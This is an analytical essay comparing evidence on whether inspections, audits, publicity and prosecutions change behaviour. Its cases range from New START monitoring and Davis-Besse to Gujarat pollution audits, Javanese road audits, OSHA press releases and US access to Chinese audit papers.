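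A permanent monitor at the gate sees every missile that leaves, including any the host would prefer not to declare, while a visiting inspector checks missiles against a list and can catch an unlisted one only by coming across it. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains why Washington accepted the loss of permanent monitoring. The Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was adding fewer than ten, and the United States had already counted them for 15 years. One American inspector called the work at Votkinsk "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect.

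In support of New START, Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, said it would allow almost twice as many inspections per facility each year as START had, in a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This is roughly right if a visit that does the work of two START inspections counts as two. On that basis, New START allowed the equivalent of 28 inspections a year at 35 Russian sites, compared with 28 at 70 sites under START. If each visit counts once, the annual rate rose from 0.40 to 0.51 per site, an increase of a little over a quarter.

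New START inspections stopped in March 2020, when the United States and Russia suspended them because of the pandemic. Each had made only two of its 18 inspections for that year, according to SIPRI. A resident team would not have needed to cross a border then, although Russia could have expelled it later, as North Korea did with its resident inspectors. In August 2022 Russia barred inspections of its sites, complaining that its own inspectors and flight crews had trouble getting visas and other documents for the United States. American officials replied that sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data.

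Losing the visits and data left the United States somewhat less certain about Russia's forces. In the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US government was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the treaty's limits in 2024. But it could not tell whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and thought it might have gone slightly over for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large violation, while the visits and data had helped check for a small one. The State Department added that some uncertainty about the exact number would have remained even with them.

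New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months later, the treaty still had no replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

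### Nuclear plants and the hole at Davis-Besse

Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants have far more freedom than the monitors at Votkinsk had. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing them at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Federal rules require the operator to give them free office space and immediate access to the plant. The rules also preserve some surprise by forbidding staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant, because those who grow familiar with a plant may become loyal to it.

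These inspectors could also call on a regulator with the power to shut the plant, yet they missed one of the most serious safety problems in the industry's history. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining, roughly three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold back the reactor's high-pressure coolant.

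The corrosion had gone on for years, and some of the signs were visible. Photographs from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits streaming down the lid. Staff had to change the filters in the building's air monitors far more often than usual because they kept clogging with boric acid and rust. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NRC inspectors had known of several such symptoms without recognising how serious they were.

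Being at the plant every day did little to help the residents check the lid, which people can examine closely only when the reactor is shut down, roughly every two years. It may even have made the filters seem less alarming, because people can get used to a nuisance that lasts for months. A visiting corrosion specialist might have seen the danger sooner. The operator, FirstEnergy, also misled the NRC. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency about the lid's condition.

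In the autumn of 2001, staff at NRC headquarters drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse by the end of the year for an inspection, because similar plants had cracked nozzles. FirstEnergy objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the cost to the company had heavily influenced that decision. Officials hundreds of miles from the plant therefore showed the same sympathy for the company that people fear in resident inspectors.

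Davis-Besse shows that access and the power to punish are not enough when the person looking at the evidence does not understand it. It does not show that resident inspectors are useless, since they may have prevented failures at other plants without anyone hearing about it. Almost every American plant has residents, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### When the bank supervisors left

Banking offers better evidence on cause and effect, because an American region lost most of its supervisors for reasons unrelated to the conduct of its banks. In 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised thrifts (savings and loan associations, which mainly lent money for housing) in five southern and south-western states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit rather than move. Only two of those who remained worked in the field, and they divided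 almost 500 thrifts between them. In later years, a supervisor normally handled no more than three.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared these thrifts with others that followed the same federal rules but had kept their supervisors. The affected thrifts raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look stronger, and more of them eventually failed. Kandrac and Schlusche found no such pattern among commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor. This makes a local property boom a less likely explanation.

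In 1986 regulators in Washington sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks of intensive checks (also described in Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*). An earlier, 2017 version of Kandrac and Schlusche's study reports that the thrifts' additional risk-taking then stopped. That strengthens the case that supervision had been restraining them, although they may also have been reacting to the surprise and threat of a sudden campaign.

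This is strong evidence for supervision but not for residence, because the supervisors who left had worked from a regional office and visited the thrifts. They could press a thrift's board to correct problems, which the separate corps of examiners could not. The written rules stayed the same after they left, but the chance that somebody would notice a dangerous loan and act on it fell. Examinations also became less frequent after the move, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of losing the supervisors from the effect of fewer examiners' visits.

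Supervisors work on site for long periods at the largest American banks. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that banks receiving more supervisory attention had less risky loans and were less volatile, without lower growth or profits. They compared banks that received different amounts of attention because of their size rank within a Federal Reserve district. This helps separate the effect of supervision from that of size, but they measured hours of attention rather than where the supervisors worked. All three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest banks, and Kandrac and Schlusche worked at the Federal Reserve Board.

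The evidence that resident inspectors can become too close to a bank comes largely from insiders at the New York Fed. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's interviewees described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and avoided challenging their own superiors. One said that capture, the tendency of regulators to adopt the outlook of the firms they regulate, had set in within weeks of starting work at a bank.

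Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and lost her job seven months later. She said her superiors fired her for refusing to soften a finding that the bank lacked an adequate conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right. In her secret recordings, released in 2014, colleagues discussed a Goldman deal that troubled them and then raised it with the bank only gently.

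These accounts are believable, but they do not show that residence caused the deference, because the pressure Segarra described came from her own managers. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides a stronger test. It compared federal and state supervisors who took turns, under a rule, examining the same state-chartered banks, and found that federal supervisors downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors. State officials may have been softer because they cared more about the local economy or because they had fewer resources. Either way, the result supports rotating inspectors or having an outside team repeat some of their work.

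### FDA offices in China and India

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened its first overseas office in China in 2008, after regulators linked contaminated Chinese heparin, a blood thinner, to dozens of American deaths. It opened offices in India soon afterwards. Staff in both countries could inspect factories without a long flight, get to know local regulators and hear of problems earlier than colleagues in the United States.

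The FDA struggled to staff these offices. The GAO reported that 46% of the authorised positions in its foreign offices were vacant in July 2016, and that the agency still had no good measure of what the offices contributed to drug safety. Delays in getting Chinese visas had also held up new inspectors. Even when posts were filled, staff who flew in from the United States made most of the inspections in both countries. The shortage later spread beyond the foreign offices. According to the GAO, 16% of the FDA's drug investigator positions were vacant by June 2024, and the agency made 36% fewer drug inspections, at home and abroad, in 2023 than in 2019.

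The other difficulty was advance notice. The FDA rarely warns American drug factories before an inspection, but the GAO found in 2019 that it often gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. That gives a company time to clean a production line and, if it is dishonest, to rewrite its records. Inspectors abroad also often relied on the factory's own staff to translate.

In a trial in 2014 and 2015, the FDA's India office inspected factories at short notice or with none, and stopped letting companies arrange its inspectors' travel. Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections with the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%. The FDA ended the trial in 2015 without publishing a full evaluation. The increase is large enough to suggest that advance notice had let factories hide violations. But the agency did not choose the factories at random, and a tougher group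 of inspectors or a riskier set of factories could account for part of the rise.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad, building on pilots in India and China. It was then making about 3,000 foreign inspections a year, compared with about 12,000 in the United States. It said it found serious problems more than twice as often abroad, even though foreign companies had advance notice of inspections. It also promised its investigators clearer rules on refusing hotels and transport from the companies they inspect.

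Of the four cases, this one comes closest to separating the effects of residence and surprise. The India office had existed for years before the trial, and on Eban's figures the results changed when the FDA changed how much notice it gave factories. Residence still made surprise easier to arrange, because an inspector who already lives in Mumbai does not need a new visa that could alert the host government. The penalty for refusing entry also helped inspectors gain access. Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection, so a factory that turns the FDA away can lose its American customers.

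## Do inspections change behaviour, and do prosecutions and penalties change it more?

The FDA's visits come with the threat of losing American customers, so it is hard to tell what they would achieve on their own. The effects of inspectors, sanctions and air strikes in Iraq are equally hard to separate. Researchers have had more success separating the effects of inspection and punishment in factories, workplaces and local governments, where officials can choose by lottery whom to inspect.

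The results suggest that inspections change behaviour, though usually not by much. The effect depends heavily on whether the inspector is independent and on what happens after a bad report. The evidence that punishment has a larger effect is weaker, because none of the researchers randomly assigned some offenders to inspection and others to prosecution.

### Auditors who depend on the factory

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's factories with a high potential to pollute have had to commission an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports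 could lose its certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit,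 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Each auditor handles several plants, so a 20% chance of a second visit to each plant gives a higher chance of rechecking an auditor's work at least once. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants, and each has an independent 20% chance of a second visit, the engineers have about an 89% chance of returning to at least one of them.

In the control group, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the engineers measured the same smoke, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance, and the new arrangement cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported violations more often at plants in the new one,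 so the improvement came mainly from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The margin of error is wide, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.40. A few very dirty control plants also raise the estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also dirty.

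The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The rise was small because plants slightly over the limit had less reason to clean up, since they could expect little more than a letter or a citation. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases when a reading was over the limit by less than half, compared with over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and they made nearly all the reductions.

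The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the effect could fade if the engineers began colluding with the auditors they were checking.

Brazil tries to keep its auditors independent by giving them little time to form personal ties in the towns they audit. The federal government recruits them on merit and sends them to a town for only two weeks, according to Ferrali and Kim in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*. They add that earlier studies found no evidence that auditors manipulated their reports. Two weeks is enough to examine a town's accounts, but an inspector would struggle to learn how a nuclear plant normally runs in that time.

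### More visits or better-aimed visits

During the audit trial, the same researchers tested whether Gujarat simply needed more inspections by the regulator's own staff. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. An earlier version of the paper reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected, and also more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet their compliance improved only slightly.

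The extra inspections were mostly poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. The random visits did not make it more likely to find extreme polluters, the plants that emitted five times the legal limit and faced serious penalties. In the inspection game model, the trial raised the chance of inspection mainly for plants with a penalty close to zero.

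Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, using a model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than the trial's direct result. To see why targeting could matter, suppose that five of 100 plants are extreme polluters. Extra visits to 50 plants chosen at random would reach two or three of the five on average, while a regulator that knew which five they were could use those 50 visits to inspect each of them ten times. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so its choices could have been better.

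Random inspections did better in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that safety officials inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a congressional committee. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment, wages, sales or firms' chances of survival.

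The lottery avoids the selection problem, but injuries are fairly rare at any one workplace, so the estimate of a 9% difference from 409 pairs is not very precise. Inspections may also prompt employers to record injuries more carefully, in which case the real improvement would be larger than the recorded one.

The Californian and Indian results conflict less than they seem to. Researchers in Gujarat measured the effect of adding visits to an existing programme, while those in California compared inspected workplaces with ones not picked in the lottery. A second visit in a year probably adds less than the first visit in several years. The cost of complying may matter too. A machine guard is often cheap and can save an employer compensation costs, whereas treating waste water costs a factory money and mostly benefits people downstream.

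A regulator can also choose whom to inspect at random from a list of likely offenders. A US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme targets the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, which typically have injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. If officials select at random within such a group, no employer on the list can rule out a visit, and inspectors spend less time at safe workplaces. This works only if the records used to compile the list are reasonably honest.

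### Certain audits and uncertain punishment

In a study of village road projects on the Indonesian island of Java, about a fifth of the money went missing even when government audits were almost certain. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) covered 608 villages that were about to build a road with a grant from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Before building began, villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that government auditors would definitely check their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%.

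Olken needed a measure of theft that did not rely on the villages' accounts or on the auditors. His engineers dug ten small holes at random points in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the likely cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is always lost during construction, for example when sand blows off a truck, so the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

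In Olken's study, about 28% of reported spending on the roads was missing in villages that did not expect an audit, compared with 19% in villages that did. The estimated reduction was 8.5 percentage points, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the audits had no effect. When Olken included culverts and retaining walls, the reduction was 9.1 points and less likely to be due to chance. But when he compared only subdistricts within the same district and stage of the programme, the reduction for the roads alone fell to 4.8 points and could have been due to chance. About eight points is a reasonable summary of the effect, and Olken judged the audits worth their cost.

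The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit when the engineers took their measurements.

The auditors recorded at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most concerned paperwork. In 38% of villages, officials had not followed the rules for buying materials, and in 17% they lacked enough receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious, but it does not prove that anyone stole the money, and prosecutors rarely pursued village officials. In the inspection game's terms, p had risen to 1 while d, the chance that an inspection produced usable evidence, was still low. The villages to which the auditors gave better administrative scores also had less money missing, so the auditors were not simply useless or bribed.

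Officials had more to fear from their neighbours than from the courts. The auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. The effect was largest in villages whose head faced re-election within two years, where the missing share fell to about 6%. But Olken did not randomise the election dates, and subgroup results are more likely to be flukes than results for a whole trial.

The audits also led project officials to give more jobs to members of their own families, a practice the auditors did not check. Some officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but the change looks more like a switch from stealing money to handing out favours. Similarly, a state under inspection may move banned work from a declared site to an undeclared one.

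### Voters, courts and careers in Brazil

In Brazil, voters and courts can both punish a mayor after a bad audit. Since 2003, the federal audit office has chosen municipalities by lottery and checked how they spent federal money. It publishes the results online and sends them to the media, according to EGAP's *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*. The lottery has picked some places more than once (Varella, in *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities), so researchers can compare places that had been audited before with places that had not.

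*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. The 20% is a relative increase, so most corrupt mayors may still have faced no legal action. The version published in 2018 uses a model of politicians' choices to estimate why corruption fell, and concludes that audits worked mostly by making politicians expect worse consequences other than losing votes. Legal punishment is the obvious candidate. The audit lottery directly supports the 8% figure, but the split between votes and other consequences also depends on the model's assumptions.

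The apparent conflict between this result and Olken's finding that audits worked best before elections may reflect the different punishments corrupt officials could realistically expect in the two places. Village officials in Java rarely faced prosecution, so their main danger was losing an election or facing an angry meeting. In Brazil, an audit measurably increased the chance of legal trouble. Both results fit the idea that officials respond to whichever punishment is likely, regardless of what other penalties the law provides.

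Ferrali and Kim found something similar among Brazilian bureaucrats. The same audits helped remove corrupt politicians from office, but the only short-run improvement among bureaucrats was in management practices. It lasted four years and was limited to highly corrupt municipalities. Brazilian law allows severe sanctions for corrupt bureaucrats, but a career official who expects to outlast both the auditors and the mayor may not take that possibility very seriously.

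Javanese officials knew that an audit was coming, and the missing share fell by about 30% of its original level. Brazilian officials had already been audited and had no special reason to expect another audit soon. Because of this difference, the two main figures do not show that audits work better in Java than in Brazil.

### One press release and 210 inspections

Publicizing violations costs regulators little money, and it seems to have been a powerful penalty in American workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers that had broken safety rules. The agency sent them to local media and trade publications when fines were at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first should get a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used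 this cutoff to estimate the effect of the publicity.

Johnson looked mainly at workplaces that had not appeared in the news. After OSHA issued a press release about another workplace, they complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. The trade magazine JLC puts the improvement in compliance at 73%. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

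OSHA's press releases depend on its inspections, because the agency can announce a large fine only after an inspector has visited a workplace and found violations. If OSHA cut its inspections sharply, it would have fewer cases to publicise, and employers would have less reason to think that they might be next. The figure of 210 applies to one more press release in a country where OSHA already inspects workplaces, and the cutoff provides good evidence only about fines near $40,000.

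Johnson and Levine's team also measured different effects. An earlier version of Johnson's paper (2017) distinguishes specific deterrence, the effect on the firm that is exposed, from general deterrence, the effect on others seeking to avoid the same treatment. The Californian study measured the change at inspected workplaces. If news of those inspections also made other employers more careful, including some in the control group, the study would have understated the value of the inspections. A regulator that measures effects only at the workplaces it inspects may make the same mistake.

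Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved safety because they feared costly reactions from their workers. Publicity is therefore less likely to work on actors that don't depend on people who could punish them. An employer that needs to keep its staff has reason to care about a bad story in the local paper. The IAEA has published unfavourable reports on North Korea for decades, but the North Korean government does not depend on readers who could punish it.

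Publicity also seems to work only when an expert has already found the violation. Olken tested public pressure in Java by sending hundreds of villagers invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average amount of missing money did not measurably change. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers could tell whether they had been paid. Villagers had less reason and less ability to check the depth of the gravel. In OSHA's case, an inspector had already found the violation, so readers did not have to.

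Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, but these reduced the missing money only when schools handed out all of them. When local leaders helped to distribute the forms, they could give them to their supporters. As with the auditors in Gujarat, the check was weaker when the people being checked helped to run it.

### Torture, prison visits and trials

Research on torture comes closest to comparing inspection with prosecution directly. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley led a study of 16 countries from 1984 to 2014. They grouped about 60 preventive measures into safeguards during detention, prosecution of torturers, monitoring of places of detention, and complaints bodies (OpenGlobalRights, *Torture prevention works, but only with the right ingredients*). Typical safeguards are telling the family about an arrest and giving the prisoner quick access to a lawyer and a doctor.

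Measuring torture is difficult because governments hide it, and reports of it may increase when a country becomes freer. Carver and Handley explained in International Law Observer that they made their own index because they thought the existing ones contained too many false changes. Their score combines the frequency, severity and geographical spread of torture, and they checked human rights reports against other documents and interviews.

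Safeguards that police followed in practice had the strongest association with less torture. Prosecution and monitoring also helped, but were less important. Complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect, although Carver and Handley note in International Law Observer that these bodies may provide victims with a remedy.

Timing probably explains much of this. A person in police custody may be in most danger in the first hours, when no monitor is likely to be in the building, and any trial for abuse usually comes years later. A lawyer who sees every prisoner soon after arrest in effect inspects every detention. Safeguards may also make later prosecutions easier, since a doctor's record of a prisoner's injuries is evidence.

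The ranking of the measures is less secure than the finding that several of them help. Petersen, in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, objects that the researchers calculated correlations without analysing how the measures affected one another. This problem is especially serious for judging visits. According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which commissioned Carver and Handley's study, the two say that many improvements in safeguards began with monitors' reports. If monitors persuade the police to call a lawyer after each arrest, anyone relying on a simple correlation will credit the safeguard with what the monitors achieved. A government that sincerely wants to end torture may also adopt several measures at once, which makes it hard to tell which one worked.

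The study provides less evidence about the newest kind of prison monitoring. The Optional Protocol to the UN's torture convention requires member states to set up national bodies that visit places of detention, but only two of the 16 countries had one operating at any point in the period. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of human rights institutions, nevertheless interprets the study as supporting unannounced visits, and lists them with safeguards and prosecution as the most effective measures.

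The case for prosecution relies more on *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (Kim and Sikkink, 2010), which used data on domestic and international trials in 100 countries that had been through a political transition and found that human rights protection improved after prosecutions. Countries that held no trials also appeared to benefit if at least four of their neighbours held them, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. This would be a form of general deterrence, like the effect of OSHA's press releases on nearby employers.

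A later article by Kim and Sikkink (2012), *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?*, found that prosecutions were especially effective in deterring torture. Prosecutions that did not end in a conviction were also associated with better human rights conditions, which suggests that prison sentences do not fully explain the effect. An officer who stands trial can lose a career and a reputation even if acquitted. Dancy and Sikkink describe the mechanism as a combination of deterrence and "normative communication", meaning that officials and the public also learn from a trial that the state now condemns such conduct.

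But governments that prosecute their own officials usually have working courts and leaders willing to confront the security forces, and both might reduce abuse even without trials. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but political will is hard to measure. The sample also consists of countries where the regime had already changed, so it provides little evidence about rulers who still control the courts.

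### How far the comparison goes

The effects cannot go on a single scale, because the researchers measured different conduct, in different people, with methods of different strength.

| Measure | Whose conduct | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, back-checked auditors in Gujarat | Audited plants | Lottery |
| Extra random inspections in Gujarat | Inspected plants | Lottery |
| Certain audits in Java | Officials expecting an audit | Lottery |
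| Safety inspections in California | Inspected workplaces | Lottery, with matched controls |
| Past audits in Brazil | Officials in audited municipalities | Lottery |
| OSHA press releases | Mainly other workplaces | Cutoff in the size of the fine |
| Safeguards, trials and prison visits | Police and prisons in 16 countries | Correlation |
| Trials of officials | Governments of 100 countries | Statistical comparison |

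Most of the evidence on inspections is experimental, and it shows modest effects. The evidence on prosecutions is not, so arguably we only suspect that trials have larger effects. Johnson's result is the strongest evidence that a penalty can change behaviour much more than additional inspections can, but the penalty was publicity about cases that came from inspections.

Inspection and punishment may also depend on each other. In Brazil, legal action became more likely after audits, and in Gujarat, honest reports mattered because the regulator was willing to cut off a plant's electricity. A penalty adds little if nobody can produce the evidence for it. Java had the reverse problem, because auditors produced plenty of findings that no prosecutor could use. A regulator that can afford only one improvement should probably strengthen whichever of the two is weaker.

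### Factories that could not refuse

Most of the people in these studies could not keep the inspector out. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. Javanese villages received their grants in three instalments and had to present accounts to an open meeting before collecting the second and third. Brazilian municipalities were spending federal money. An American employer can ask an inspector for a warrant, but the inspector can then seek one from a court. None of these inspectors faced a choice like the one the IAEA faces when a government closes a site to its inspectors.

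The closest case to refusal was in Gujarat, where roughly 30% of the plants in the audit trial filed no report in a given year. On paper, these plants risked being closed and losing their water and electricity. Some had shut or claimed that the rule did not apply to them, but others appear to have taken the risk. The reform made audits more honest but did not noticeably change the filing rate.

Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at all plants, whether or not the plants had filed. When they looked only at plants that had filed, the reform's effect on pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance. A study limited to the plants that cooperated would therefore have underestimated the reform's effect. Duflo and colleagues suspect that some of the dirtiest plants in the control group did not file.

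The two torture studies deal with states, but the problem remains, because prison monitors need a government's consent and a government that tortures as a matter of policy has good reason to refuse. Officials can usually be tried only after such a government has lost power. In Syria, inspectors also gained wider access only after Assad fell.

The findings about the inspectors should apply most widely. An auditor who needs the client's goodwill has a reason to distort the report in the client's favour, whether the client is a dye works or a government, and random checks by a separate team can catch this in either case. The size of the effect on the inspected party is much less likely to carry over, because it depended on plants being unable to refuse the new auditors. If Gujarat's factories could have refused them without penalty, the dirtiest ones, which made nearly all the reductions, would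 have had the strongest reason to do so.

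## Can sanctions and trade restrictions secure access across a border?

A prosecutor in Los Angeles can get a warrant to search a warehouse in California but not a factory in Shenzhen. American police also can't arrest the factory's manager unless he travels somewhere that will hand him over. If the Chinese government refuses to help, the United States has no power comparable to that of Gujarat's regulator, which could cut off a plant's electricity.

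A government that cannot compel inspection abroad may still control something the other side wants, such as a listing on an American stock exchange, advanced computer chips or access to American customers. Threatening to take this away raises the penalty for refusing inspection, although a moderate threat may secure some access but less than inspectors need.

### The long refusal over Chinese audits

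The approach has worked most clearly with auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and how, and judge whether that evidence supports the audit opinion. Foreign firms that audit US-listed companies must accept the same inspections.

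China resisted for more than a decade. In 2009 its market regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), restricted American access to audit papers, citing national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*. The two countries agreed in 2013 to share documents for investigations, but the CSRC could still withhold papers it considered sensitive, according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU Entered Into Between US PCAOB and Chinese Regulators*. The PCAOB (2013) later added a note to its announcement of the deal, saying that China had not cooperated enough to give it timely access to documents and testimony. A pilot inspection in 2016 ended in deadlock.

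Flook reports in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* that by 2021 Chinese officials were insisting on reviewing the papers before American inspectors saw them. Other countries also had secrecy laws, but the PCAOB had reached workable agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities.

Punishing the audit firms had not solved the problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, fined the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks $500,000 each for withholding documents from a fraud investigation. International Tax Review's *Sigh of relief for Big 4 in China* reported that the SEC also dropped a six-month suspension. The firms argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand over the documents. A larger fine might have driven them out of the American market, but only the Chinese government could grant access.

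### Access under threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. That December the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB found, three years in a row, that a foreign government was preventing full inspections of the company's auditor. The PCAOB (2021) made its first such finding in December 2021. It covered dozens of audit firms, 15 of which had signed audit reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion in all.

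China wanted the companies facing the new penalty to be able to raise money abroad, so its government had a reason to negotiate. In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement that met three conditions the PCAOB (2022) had set. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its staff would see complete audit papers and could keep what they needed, and they could question anyone involved in an audit.

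More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the agreement. They inspected eight audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The sample included the kind of large state-owned companies whose audit papers China had previously withheld. On the first day of fieldwork, one firm disclosed new information and the inspectors added another audit to their list. Late additions are a useful test because the firm has less time to tidy the file.

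The PCAOB reported that China had provided everything it asked for, and in December 2022 it withdrew the previous year's finding. But the PCAOB was judging the success of its own negotiations, and it is easier for inspectors to confirm that they received every file they requested than to confirm that nobody had altered the files.

The timing suggests that the threat worked. China had refused for years under milder pressure, then opened its auditors' files within two years of the law. But China had other reasons to want calmer markets in 2022, and some companies avoided inspection by leaving American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing low trading volumes and the cost of staying. Their departure may also have made the agreement easier for China to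 accept, since Americans would not inspect those companies' future audits.

### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB reported in 2023 that its inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits they reviewed and in three of the four by PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means the auditor did not gather enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

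These rates were far higher than those of the same networks' US firms. In the same inspection cycle, inspectors found deficiencies in 29.6% of 54 audits by KPMG's US firm and 9.3% of those by PwC's, according to Brasseur (2024). But eight audits are too few for a reliable rate, and the inspectors deliberately chose risky ones. The PCAOB also said that it often found similar problems when it first inspected a country. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, stressed in December 2022 that the decision to lift the finding was about access, not audit quality, and noted that inspectors had found numerous deficiencies.

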